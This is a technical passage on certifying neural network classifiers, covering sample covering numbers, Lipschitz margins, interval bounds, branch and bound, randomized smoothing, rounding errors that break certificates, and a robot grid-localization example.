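*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) examines what happens when random samples miss something important. Language models wrote simulators from recorded runs, and a test accepted a simulator if it reproduced those runs. In one task, a cart could hit a wall, but in the rarest setting this happened in only 0.24% of random runs. At that rate, there is a 79% chance that 100 runs all miss the wall. In the tasks with a simple barrier like this, whenever the sample missed the barrier, the test accepted a simulator without it, and a planner using that simulator drove into the barrier.

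Having a sample in every cell does not prove that the network is right throughout each cell, but Khoury and Hadfield-Menell give conditions under which a set of samples does guarantee this. They use a *δ-cover*, a set of samples such that every possible input is within δ of one of them. The size of the smallest such set is the *covering number*. For a surface of intrinsic dimension k, it is proportional to the surface's k-dimensional volume divided by δ^k.

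Let ρ be the distance from the data to the best possible boundary between classes. An input perturbed by up to r is within r + δ of some sample of its own class and at least 2ρ − r from every sample of another class. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest sample therefore labels the input correctly if δ is at most 2(ρ − r). If training guarantees the right label only within ρ of each sample, δ must be at most ρ − r, half as much.

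In the room, ρ is zero because the cells touch, so no set of samples is dense enough. If the engineer leaves out all positions within 0.2 m of a grid line, ρ is 0.2 m. With r = 0.1 m, the nearest-sample classifier then needs a grid of 625 samples, while the other guarantee requires 2,500, which is 4 times as many. In six dimensions, it would require 64 times as many.

These samples cover only the real inputs, not the noisy ones around them. If the real inputs are 1,024-pixel images that form a flat two-dimensional sheet, and noise can move an image by a Euclidean distance as large as δ, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's bound implies that covering the noisy inputs too takes over 300 times as many samples as covering the sheet alone with a grid.

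Covering numbers also appear in statistical guarantees, which limit the average error rather than the error at every state. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues (2021), in *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples*, consider classifiers that choose their label at random, with probabilities that change only slightly when the input does. The true error rate exceeds the error rate on n training samples by at most about √(N × K / n) plus the allowed change in the probabilities, where N is the covering number of the inputs at the perturbation radius and K is the number of classes. If the inputs are positions in the room and r is 0.1 m, N is 2,500 and K is 100. Reducing the square root to 0.1 would take 25 million samples, ignoring the constant factor. Pinot, Meunier and colleagues note that the bound doesn't always avoid the problems of high dimension.

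### From sample spacing to a certified error

With Lipschitz constants, a finite sample can give a bound at every state. Recent work on controllers uses this for networks that output numbers. *Model predictive control* chooses each action by solving an optimisation problem about the system's future behaviour, which can be too slow for small hardware. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, train a network to imitate such a controller. They design the controller in advance to tolerate any error up to ε in its actions. The network then has to stay within ε of the controller at every state, which they establish as follows:

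1. At each training sample, the network's output is within ε_D of the controller's.
2. Between a sample and a state at distance δ from it, the controller's output changes by at most L_MPC × δ and the network's by at most L_NN × δ.
3. The error at that state is therefore at most ε_D + (L_MPC + L_NN) × δ.
4. This is at most ε if every state has a sample within δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN).

The number of samples grows as (R/δ)^d, where d is the dimension of the state. The main example is a simulated chemical reactor whose state consists of four concentrations, each between 0.05 and 0.45 mol per litre. With ε = 0.05, ε_D = 0.01, L_MPC = 3.15 and L_NN = 3.5, the distance δ is 0.0060. A grid over the whole range would have about 20 million points, but the controller can operate safely in only about a third of the range, which leaves 6,417,883 samples.

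The number of samples depends on the Lipschitz constants as well as the dimension. A second example, a drone moving vertically, has only two state coordinates but took 1,231,052 samples because the Lipschitz constants were 20 and 25.

The reactor network has only about 2,300 parameters, which shows how much the four resource requirements can differ. It computes an action in 0.59 ms on average, compared with 20.73 ms for the original controller. In 16,000 test evaluations, its largest error was 0.00086, less than a fiftieth of the permitted 0.05, so the sample was probably much denser than necessary.

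The guarantee has two gaps. Alsmeier and colleagues computed L_NN from the network's weights, which gives a true upper bound, but they estimated L_MPC numerically at 10,000 points, and the controller could be steeper elsewhere. The argument also requires the controller to behave smoothly between each state and its sample, which dense spacing alone doesn't ensure.

The method has no cell classifier, but each sample corresponds to a cell centre. A table that stored the controller's action at each centre and returned it throughout the cell would have no L_NN or ε_D term in its error bound. With the same estimate of L_MPC, δ could be 0.016, and about 133,000 centres would be enough, 48 times fewer. A cell classifier could use the same centres, but it would still need a proof that it assigns each input to the right cell.

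*Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control* (Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee, 2025) relates the error to the size of the network. It treats linear systems with disturbances and assumes that the ideal controller is Lipschitz continuous. A theorem guarantees that a ReLU network with a given width and depth can approximate the controller everywhere, with an error that shrinks roughly like (width × depth)^(−2/d), where d is the full state dimension. Halving the error takes about twice the product of width and depth for d = 2, and eight times for d = 6. The theorem also requires a width of at least 3^(d+4) × d, which is 26,244 neurons for a system with four state coordinates, whereas the reactor network has 32 neurons per layer.

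The theorem proves that a suitable network exists, but Ganguly and colleagues found it hard in practice to ensure that training produces one. Their alternative, which interpolates between solutions at grid points, has a complete procedure with a guaranteed error bound, but they recommend it only for problems with at most five dimensions.

### Splitting only where the proof fails

Verifiers commonly split only the boxes they could not decide, a method called *branch and bound*. An example is the box on which the proof failed in the discussion of interval bounds, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The neuron in that example computes y = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂), and interval bounds prove the label only if the range of y is narrower than 0.5, the constant difference between the two scores.

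1. On the whole box, the range of y is [0, 0.9], and the proof fails.
2. The verifier halves the box along x₂, which contributes most to the width of the range. The halves give [0.2, 0.9] and [0, 0.6], and both fail.
3. It halves both along x₁. One of the four quarters gives [0, 0.4], which proves the label there. The other three have ranges exactly 0.5 wide and just fail.
4. It halves these three along x₂ again. All six pieces have ranges 0.35 wide, and the proof is complete.

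The final division has seven boxes, while an even grid of boxes the size of the smallest one has eight. The verifier computed bounds 13 times, including failed attempts, so the even grid would have taken less computation. Adaptive splitting helps little when, as in this example, the difficulty is about the same everywhere.

An adaptive grid needs far fewer cells than an even one when only a small part of the input space requires fine cells. Suppose a proof covers 100 square metres and needs cells 0.1 m wide in one square metre around a doorway, where the right steering angle changes quickly, and cells 1 m wide elsewhere. An even grid has 10,000 cells, while an adaptive one has 99 + 100 = 199. Adaptive division could also reduce the number of reactor samples, because the steepest slope anywhere currently determines their spacing everywhere. Alsmeier and colleagues list such a division of the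 state space as future work.

The savings are smaller if the difficult states lie along a whole border. A border has one fewer dimension than the space, so the number of small boxes of width h grows like (R/h)^(d−1). In six dimensions with R/h = 100, this reduces the number of boxes from 10^12 to on the order of 10^10.

Verifiers can also discard part of a box without splitting it. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) does this with a linear function, produced by some kinds of bound propagation, that is never larger than the true margin. Wherever this function is positive, the label is proved. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both range from 0 to 1 and the function is x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 0.4. It is positive whenever x₁ exceeds 0.4, so the verifier can cut the box down to x₁ between 0 and 0.4 and continue with 40% of the original area. On some benchmarks this reduced the number of subproblems by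 as much as 96%, although the number can still grow exponentially with the depth of the splitting.

For inputs with many coordinates, such as images, a verifier can split on neurons instead of input coordinates, treating the cases "this ReLU passes its input" and "this ReLU outputs zero" separately. If m neurons can switch between these two cases within the box, there can be up to 2^m combinations to check.

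If the bounds on a box of width h are off by up to C × h, the proof succeeds once C × h is smaller than the true margin. Halving the margin therefore means halving the width of the boxes, which takes 2^d times as many boxes to cover the same region in d dimensions. At a border between two labels the margin is zero, so the proof fails on any box that touches the border, however small. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) use small margins to make hard test problems in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*. They compute the exact distance at which a network's label changes, then test whether verifiers can prove that the label stays the same within a slightly smaller distance.

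Adaptive splitting cannot reduce the number of answers. The volume argument holds however easy the proof is, so estimating position to within 0.5 m takes 100 answers even if one check can cover the whole room. For a camera, the box size that gives a useful error bound has to be measured, as Yang and Rinard did for their road camera.

Smaller cells may also stop helping because something else limits the result. Modares, Kiumarsi and Modares (2026), in *Data-based Low-conservative Nonlinear Safe Control Learning*, give an example from control, without a neural network or a cell classifier. They design a controller for a simulated robot arm with a soft joint and prove that the arm's state never leaves a certain region. The region is a scaled copy of a fixed shape, and a larger scale means the guarantee covers more states. Their proof checks conditions at the corners of each cell and adds an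 allowance for how far the nonlinear terms can bend between corners. The allowance shrinks with the square of the cell's width.

The arm has four state coordinates, but only the angle and speed of the link enter the nonlinear terms, so Modares and colleagues divide only those two. One cell gives a scale of 0.445, a 2 by 2 division gives 0.791, and 4 by 4 and 8 by 8 divisions both give 0.891. By 4 by 4, the allowance for bending is probably too small to matter, and the limit on the motor's speed determines how large the region can be. Dividing each of the four coordinates into eight parts would have produced 4,096 cells and probably the same scale as the 4 by 4 division, which has 16.

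## How to train the classifier and certify one prediction

Once the engineer has fixed the grid, training the classifier and certifying its answer for one picture takes seven steps:

1. Sample positions in every cell of the room and reserve some of them for testing.
2. Photograph the robot at each position, or render the picture in a simulator, with the lighting and noise the robot will meet in use.
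3. Label each picture with the cell that contains the robot.
4. Choose a *loss*, a formula that gives each prediction a penalty.
5. Train the network to reduce the average loss.
6. For each reserved picture, check the label against the known position and compute a certified radius.
7. Convert the result to an error bound, which is half a cell width in each coordinate if the label is right and the certified radius is at least r.

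The first five steps are routine in localization. *DeepCell* (2024), for instance, locates phones from the signal strengths of nearby cell towers. It assigns each training scan to one square of a virtual grid, and its network outputs a probability for every square. *DeepCell* has no equivalent of the last two steps.

The reserved pictures should come from positions that training did not use. Video frames a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so a random split of a video puts near-copies of the training pictures into the reserved set. *MAPLE-RF* avoids a similar leak by dividing its 2,400 simulated room layouts into training, validation and test groups before it makes several partial maps of each room.

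### Wrong cells near and far

The usual loss for a classifier is *cross-entropy*. The network turns its scores into probabilities that add up to 1, and the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the true class's probability. The loss does not depend on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. Polat, Ergenc and colleagues (2022) illustrate this in *Class Distance Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss for Ulcerative Colitis Severity Estimation* with three predictions for four ordered classes, where class 0 is the true one.

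| | Prediction 1 | Prediction 2 | Prediction 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 0 (true) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Class 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Class 2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Class 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Distance-weighted loss | 0.57 | 0.82 | 1.28 |

The last row shows the loss they propose instead:

−Σ log(1 − pᵢ) × |i − c|^α

pᵢ is the predicted probability of class i, c is the true class, and a larger α penalizes distant classes more heavily. The table uses α = 1. Polat and colleagues trained networks to grade bowel inflammation from 0 to 3 in endoscope pictures. On the best of three architectures, their loss raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.8% and lowered the average error from 0.253 to 0.215 grades. *Squared Earth Mover's Distance-based Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2016) had already used the distance |i − j| between ordered classes in a different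 loss, based on how far probability must move to turn the prediction into the right answer.

On a two-dimensional grid, the distance must be the distance between cell centres, not the difference between their numbers. If the room's cells are numbered from 0 to 99 row by row, cells 19 and 20 are at opposite walls, while cells 13 and 23 touch.

Another remedy is to keep cross-entropy but change the target. A *one-hot* target gives the true cell probability 1 and all others 0, which, according to *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning* (2026), erases the numerical distance between bins. A distance-weighted target also gives some probability to nearby cells. *MAPLE-RF* compared the two targets in simulated rooms 10 m square, with 2,209 candidate points about 0.21 m apart, when the robot had only a partial map. Distance-weighted targets raised the share of estimates within 1 m of the right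 grid point from 49.2% to 63.9% when training included partial maps, but lowered it from 18.0% to 13.3% when training used only complete maps. All the networks used the same random seed, so these differences, especially the smaller one, could be chance.

Distance-weighted targets also limit the margin between neighbouring cells. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, prove that when the targets are fixed probabilities, the loss is lowest when the score difference between two classes equals the logarithm of the ratio of their targets. With one-hot targets, a larger margin always lowers the loss. For a transmitter exactly on one of *MAPLE-RF*'s grid points, the bell curve that spreads the target has a width of 0.3125 m, so the ideal margin is 0.22 over the adjacent cell and 0.89 over a cell two steps away. At a given Lipschitz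 constant, such a target makes an exact label harder to certify than a one-hot target does. It is better suited to a certificate that accepts adjacent cells. None of these works on ordered classes or distance-weighted targets measured certified accuracy, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A certificate for the label does not cover an estimate calculated as the average of all bin centres, weighted by their probabilities. *From Regression to Classification* (2025), which predicts the energies of groups of atoms, reports this average. If a network assigns 51% probability to a cell centred on 2.5 m and 49% to one centred on 7.5 m, the estimate from the label is 2.5 m, but the average is 4.95 m.

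### Half the margin

The certified radius derived earlier is the margin divided by 2L. If no score can change by more than the input does, L is 1 and the certified radius is half the margin.

A classifier that receives the robot's position directly can reach the largest radius possible. Suppose each cell's score is the negative of the infinity-norm distance from the position to the cell's centre. By the triangle inequality, moving the robot by r changes every distance by at most r, so L is 1. For example, a position 0.2 m from the nearest border of a 1 m wide cell is 0.3 m from that cell's centre and 0.7 m from the centre of the cell across the border. The scores are −0.3 and −0.7, so the margin is 0.4 and the certified radius is 0.2 m, which equals the distance to the border.

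This works for cubes of any width w in any number of dimensions. If the nearest border between two cells is b away from the state and the outer edge of the space is no closer, the state is w/2 − b from its own cell's centre and w/2 + b from the centre across that border. The centres of all other cells are at least w/2 + b away, because each of those cells lies behind a border at least b away. The margin is therefore 2b and the radius is b.

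Near a border, b is close to zero, and no network can certify a useful radius for an exact label. The same argument can certify a list of acceptable labels. The best score on the list falls by at most r, and the best score off the list rises by at most r, so half the gap between them is a certified radius for the whole list. Suppose the robot is 0.05 m from the right-hand border of its cell and midway between the upper and lower borders. The cells on both sides of the right-hand border count as correct, and they score −0.45 and −0.55. The centres of the cells directly above and below these two are 1 m away in the infinity norm, so the best score off the list is −1. Half the gap between −0.45 and −1 is 0.275, so a measurement error below 0.275 m cannot produce a label off the list. Both listed centres are within 0.55 m of the robot.

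### Networks built from distances

A single layer of *infinity-distance neurons* computes these scores. *Towards Certifying ℓ∞ Robustness using Neural Networks with ℓ∞-dist Neurons* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2021) introduced this type of neuron, which outputs the infinity-norm distance between its inputs and its weights, plus a constant. For the room, the engineer uses one neuron per cell, sets its two weights to the coordinates of the cell's centre and its constant to zero, and flips the sign of the output. The 100 neurons then classify every position correctly, with the exact certified radius and without any training data.

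The classifier must be trained when its input is a picture, because nobody can write down the weights that turn brightness values into a position. Training can also help when the classifier reads the state directly but a table with one entry per cell would be too large, such as a table of steering commands for 10^12 cells. If the labels give only position, the engineer doesn't need a table and can round each coordinate separately.

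For images, Zhang and colleagues stack several layers of these neurons. Each layer has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the infinity norm, so the whole network does too, regardless of its weights. One run of the network gives both the label and its certified radius. They also prove that such networks can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1 on a bounded region, using layers only slightly wider than the number of inputs. Their proof places a grid of points in the input space and puts a pyramid of slope 1 at each point, with its tip at the function's value. No pyramid rises above the function, and if the grid is fine, the highest pyramid at any point is close to the function's value there. The grid is used only in the proof, and the network does not identify its cells.

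These networks are hard to train because the output of an infinity-distance neuron depends on only one input at a time, the one with the largest difference. Ordinary training therefore updated less than 1% of the weights in a full pass through the data. Zhang and colleagues instead begin with a smoother distance, the p-norm, which adds up the p-th powers of all differences and takes the p-th root. They start at p = 8, gradually raise p to 1,000, and switch to the infinity norm for the last part of training. The certificate requires this switch because a p-norm neuron with n inputs can amplify an infinity-norm change by a factor of n^(1/p). For their layers of 5,120 neurons, that factor is 2.9 at p = 8 and still 1.009 at p = 1,000.

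Standard *batch normalization* shifts and rescales the values in each layer. Rescaling would also change the Lipschitz constant, so the network uses only the shift. In the best version, two ordinary layers follow the distance layers. The distance layers cannot enlarge a perturbation, so they map a box of radius r around the picture into a box of radius r around their output, and interval bounds are needed only for the last two layers.

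Zhang and colleagues also give a theorem that bounds the error rate on new images, but the bound is too loose to explain their results. One term in the bound is proportional to depth times width squared, divided by the square root of the number of training samples. With 6 layers, 5,120 neurons per layer and 50,000 samples, this term is about 700,000, ignoring constants, while an error rate cannot exceed 1.

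### Training with interval bounds

An engineer who prefers an ordinary ReLU network can make it easier to certify by putting the interval bounds into the loss. *Interval bound propagation* training computes the cross-entropy from the lowest possible score of the true cell and the highest possible scores of all the others. In the small network from the discussion of intervals, a perturbation radius of 0.1 put score A in [1.0, 1.9] and score B in [0.5, 1.4]. If A is the true cell, the training loss uses 1.0 for A and 1.4 for B, which gives 0.91. The actual loss is 0.47 at every input in the box, because A always exceeds B by 0.5. Training on the larger loss adjusts the weights so that the intervals shrink.

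This loss is an upper limit on the worst loss inside the box. Adversarial training uses the worst example an attack finds, which gives only a lower limit. Melis and colleagues show that this difference matters for certification. One network that they trained against attacks kept 72.4% accuracy under a strong attack on CIFAR-10, with r = 2/255, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten pictures within 1,000 seconds each. A network of the same architecture, trained with interval bounds as well, had 68.4% accuracy under attack and 65.1% certified accuracy. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 79.2%, compared with 88.7% for the first network.

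Training usually starts with a tiny box, because the intervals of an untrained network are so wide that the loss is of little use. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) describes a typical schedule for CIFAR-10, in which the box's radius grows steadily from zero to 8/255 over the first 100 passes through the data and stays there for another 100. This recipe combines intervals with tighter linear bounds, and a picture counts as certified only if the true class provably scores higher than every other class.

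Melis and colleagues report that training methods based on tighter bounds consistently do worse than plain intervals, and they cite earlier work that attributes this to a loss that is less smooth and harder to minimize. The best recent methods loosen the requirement further by mixing interval bounds with adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues train the network to give attacked pictures the same probabilities that an adversarially trained "teacher" network gives the clean ones, and they add the interval loss with a small weight. They tried weights between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Lowering the weight at first improved both ordinary and certified accuracy, but beyond some point certified accuracy collapsed.

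The mixed loss is no longer an upper bound, but the certificates remain valid because a separate verifier, which combines linear bounds with branch and bound, checks the finished network. Training can use any loss as long as this final check is sound. Whether interval bounds can certify a suitable network at all is a separate question.

### Randomized smoothing

*Randomized smoothing* works with any classifier, even one too large for a verifier. It replaces the network's answer with a vote among many noisy copies of the input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the radius that researchers now use, and their procedure is as follows:

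1. Add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, run the network on 100 such copies, and note the most frequent label.
2. Run the network on 100,000 new copies and count how often that label appears.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above one half, report the label with certified radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

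Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal distribution has probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If the probabilities of the best and second-best labels have separate bounds p_A and p_B, the radius is

(σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

This is another margin certificate. Cohen and colleagues point to later work showing that Φ⁻¹ of a label's probability has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ in the Euclidean norm. If we use these values as scores, dividing the margin by 2L gives this formula.

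Suppose a network reads a position along a line and always names the correct cell, the cells are 1 m wide, and the robot is 0.2 m from a border. With σ = 0.1 m, about 97.7% of the noisy copies stay in the robot's cell. The true radius is 0.2 m, and 100,000 samples certify about 0.197 m of it. With σ = 0.5 m, many copies cross one border or the other, so only 60% of the votes go to the correct cell. Even if that share were known exactly, step 4 would give a radius of only 0.13 m. The noise therefore has to be small compared with the cell. For pictures, the noise must not hide the difference between neighbouring cells. The network should also train on noisy pictures, since it will receive only noisy ones.

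Each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being false. If an engineer certifies 10,000 pictures, the expected number of false certificates may be as high as ten. Keeping the chance of even one false certificate below 1% requires a confidence of 99.9999% for each picture. This reduces the certified radius only slightly, from 3.81σ to 3.64σ if all 100,000 copies agree.

The sampling takes more time. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify one CIFAR-10 picture on a 2019-era graphics card, and 110 seconds to certify one full-size photograph. The certificate applies to the vote, so the robot also has to use the vote while driving. A vote with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds per full-size photograph, but the system abstained on 12% of the photographs. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%.

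The certified region is a Euclidean ball. If each of d pixels changes by r, the Euclidean size of the change is r√d, so a smoothing radius R covers an infinity-norm radius of only R/√d. The robot's picture has 1,024 pixels, so √d is 32. With σ = 0.25 and a unanimous vote, R is 0.95 and the infinity-norm radius is 0.030, which is enough for the r of 0.01 used earlier. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same vote covers a change of only 0.0025 per pixel, less than one step on the usual scale of 255 brightness levels. Cohen and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot certify any region larger than the ball, so a better formula would not increase the infinity-norm radius.

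They argue that larger pictures stay readable under more noise, which allows a larger σ. Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, stress instead that an upper limit on the Euclidean radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. But the typical total size of the noise is also a factor in that limit, and it grows with √d if σ stays fixed, so the two factors cancel. In Xia and colleagues' graph of the decline, σ itself shrinks as 1/√d. Their method splits a picture into two smaller ones and smooths each separately. If both votes are as clear as the vote on the full picture, the radius grows by a factor of √2.

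### What the certificates prove and cost

| Certificate | What it guarantees | Work per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Margin with a known Lipschitz constant | Same label within margin/2L | One run of the network |
| Interval bounds | Same label throughout a chosen box | About two runs |
| Branch and bound | Same label throughout a chosen box, or a counterexample if the search finishes | Exponential time in the worst case |
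| Randomized smoothing | Same vote within a Euclidean ball, at a chosen confidence | About 100,000 runs |

The margin suits a robot best because it gives a new radius for every picture with almost no extra computation, but it requires a network built or trained to have a small L. Branch and bound can prove labels that faster methods miss, but it is more useful before deployment than while the robot is operating. Smoothing suits networks that are too large for the other methods when the relevant disturbance is Euclidean, such as a strong change in a few pixels.

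### Benchmark results since 2021

Infinity-distance networks set records when they appeared. On CIFAR-10 with r = 8/255, Zhang and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 35.42%, compared with 33.38% for the best earlier method. The table compares their results with the best figures in 2026. All radii are measured in the infinity norm.

| Benchmark | r | Infinity-distance networks, 2021 | Best ReLU network, 2026 | Best of any design |
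|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 93.09% | 93.98% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 35.42% | 35.84% | 41.78% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 16.31% | 28.19% | 28.19% |

The ReLU results come from Melis and colleagues. SortNet, another architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1, has the highest CIFAR-10 figure. It originally reached 40.39%, and *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) improved this by adding synthetic training images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) still calls Lipschitz-based methods the unquestioned leaders at this radius.

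Some of the progress comes from better tuning of old methods. In the 2021 comparison, plain interval training had a certified accuracy of 29.19% on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. In the 2026 comparison it had 35.28%, almost the same as the infinity-distance networks and only half a point below the best new ReLU method. On TinyImageNet, newer methods did much better than well-tuned interval training, with 28.19% against 19.82%.

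Higher certified accuracies reported elsewhere are often for a different norm. *LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz certificates to networks with billions of parameters and reports them for Euclidean radii such as 36/255. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture change by the same amount, that radius allows each to change by about 0.65/255. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a network with 70.6% certified accuracy at the Euclidean radius 36/255 but only 21.0% accuracy under attack at the infinity-norm radius 8/255. Its certified accuracy at the infinity-norm radius can therefore be at most 21.0%.

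None of these benchmarks measures cell classification. A robot constantly crosses borders where one cell gradually turns into the next, and no such border exists between frogs and trucks. The benchmarks also count every wrong label equally, while a robot can often tolerate being assigned to a neighbouring cell. Pictures of one room from a fixed camera also vary far less than photographs of frogs. A robot's certified accuracy could therefore be much higher or much lower than 41.78%, so the engineer has to measure it on the actual grid and camera.

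### When rounding breaks a certificate

The proofs above assume exact arithmetic, but computers round. Near one million, 32-bit floating-point numbers are 0.0625 apart. Suppose a network adds a million to each score and then subtracts it. For a position 0.22 m from the border of a 1 m cell, the correct scores are −0.28 and −0.72. Rounding changes them to −0.25 and −0.75, so the apparent certified radius is 0.25 m, although the border is only 0.22 m away.

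In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested how serious this is for Euclidean margin certificates. He examined a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions but assumes that the network also computes exactly. For three normally trained networks, he found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. A search among ordinary test images found none at the radii people care about.

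Murray then altered the MNIST network by adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the next. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at the standard radius, but for 24 of them Murray found a nearby image with a different label. A similar change to a CIFAR-10 network produced 370 false certificates, 7.9% of the total. To fix this, he calculates how far rounding can move the scores anywhere in the ball and requires a margin large enough to cover that as well. The check still takes milliseconds and rejects every certificate he had shown to be false.

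Floating-point rounding can also make smoothing's certificates wrong. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2022) built a classifier that subtracts a fixed number *a* from its input, adds it back, and checks whether the result equals the input. In exact arithmetic it always does, but on a computer the check almost always succeeds if the input is *a* plus noise and often fails if it is another number plus noise. The classifier's output therefore depends on which point the noise was added to, and smoothing no longer averages over neighbouring inputs as the proof requires. With *a* = 210/255, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around *a*, although the label at zero, about 0.82 away, was different.

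The same trick gave a classifier a certified accuracy of 100% at radius 3 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, even though every image had a wrongly classified neighbour within distance 1. Voráček and Hein also devised a sound version of smoothing that takes almost no extra time for ordinary digital images. On the normal classifiers they tried, it gave nearly the same certificates as the usual method. Rounding seems to be a small problem for honestly trained networks, but an engineer who buys a network from someone else has good reason to use the sound version.

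### Certified mistakes and missing cells

A valid certificate can belong to a wrong label, but the engineer can count these mistakes on the reserved pictures because their correct answers are known. Suppose 870 of 1,000 test pictures have a correct label with a sufficient radius, and another 25 have a wrong label with a sufficient radius. Then 25 of the 895 certified answers, or 2.8%, are wrong. This error rate can't be worked out from certified accuracy alone, which counts a certified mistake and a failed proof in the same way. The engineer should also record how far each of the 25 wrong estimates is from the correct cell, since choosing an adjacent cell may be harmless but choosing one in the opposite corner is not.

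An average over the test set can also hide a bad cell. If the network is always wrong in one of 100 equally common cells, certified accuracy can still be 99%. A small test set may miss that cell, since 100 random pictures leave about 37 of the 100 cells empty. The solution is to test a fixed number of pictures in every cell and report the accuracy of the worst cell alongside the average.

The engineer has to test a fairly large number of pictures from each cell. If ten random pictures from a cell all pass, the engineer can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than 26% of the pictures from that cell would fail. Lowering that bound to below 1% takes 299 pictures per cell without a failure, or 29,900 for the whole room. Computing margin certificates for that many pictures takes minutes, whereas smoothing takes about five days at 15 seconds per picture.

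## Whether a network that interval bounds can certify exists

A network may name the right cell at every position in the room while interval bounds are too loose to prove it. The fault can lie in how the network computes its scores and not in the scores themselves. Take a score that is 1 when x is negative, falls in a straight line to 0 at x = 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Two small ReLU networks compute it exactly:

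- 1 − ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − 1)
- ReLU(1 − ReLU(x))

If x lies between 0 and 2, the true range of the score is [0, 1]. In the first network, ReLU(x) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x − 1) in [0, 1], so interval bounds give [−1, 2] for their difference. In the second, 1 − ReLU(x) lies in [−1, 1], and the outer ReLU narrows this to [0, 1], which is exact. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019) give a similar pair of networks in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*. They prove that, for any tolerance above zero, every continuous function can be approximated by a network whose interval bounds are accurate to within that tolerance.

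### What the existence theorems guarantee

Let f be a continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and let η be the tolerance. The theorem guarantees a ReLU network N that works for every box B in the region. If l and u are the lowest and highest values of f on B, then

[l + η, u − η] ⊆ interval bounds of N on B ⊆ [l − η, u + η]

Certification requires the second inclusion because it limits how far the bounds can overshoot. When the box is a single point, the statement reduces to the classical result that a network can approximate any continuous function to within η.

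The interval bounds hold for N, which only approximates f, so they may not hold for f. In one of the paper's examples, f(x) = 3x − x³ and the tolerance is 1.6. On the box from −1 to 1, f ranges from −2 to 2, while the interval bounds of N are [−2, 1.2]. The upper bound is correct for N, so N(1) is at least 0.8 below f(1) = 2.

Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extended the theorem to *squashable* activation functions. A function is squashable if it never decreases and levels off on both sides, like the sigmoid, or if it can be used to build a function that does. ReLU qualifies because ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)) is 0 for x ≤ −1 and 1 for x ≥ 0.

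### An indicator for one cell

Both proofs build networks out of *indicators*, which are close to 1 inside a box and close to 0 outside a slightly larger one. To indicate whether the robot's x-coordinate lies between 2 and 3 m, the network of Wang and colleagues takes a step that rises just before 2 m and subtracts another that rises just after 3 m.

The sigmoid σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is within 0.01 of its limits once z is below −4.6 or above 4.6. To fit the whole rise into a grid spacing h of 0.1 m, the network multiplies its input by 2 × 4.6 / 0.1 = 92. The indicator is

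σ(92(x − 1.95)) − σ(92(x − 3.05))

| Range of x | First step | Second step | Bounds on the indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 m | [0.99, 1] | [0, 0.01] | [0.98, 1] |
| 0 to 1.9 m | [0, 0.01] | [0, 0] | [0, 0.01] |
| 3.1 to 10 m | [1, 1] | [0.99, 1] | [0, 0.01] |
| 1.8 to 3.2 m | [0, 1] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |

The bounds are nearly exact in the first three rows. In the last row they include −1, although the indicator is never negative. This happens because interval arithmetic treats the two steps as independent.

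For a square cell, the network adds the indicators of the two coordinates. Inside the cell, the interval bounds guarantee a sum of at least 1.96. If the robot is at least 0.1 m outside the cell in either coordinate, the sum is at most 1.01. A final sigmoid, σ(92(sum − 1.91)), maps the first range to at least 0.99 and the second to practically 0. It also keeps the output bounds between 0 and 1 for every box, however loose the bounds on the sum are.

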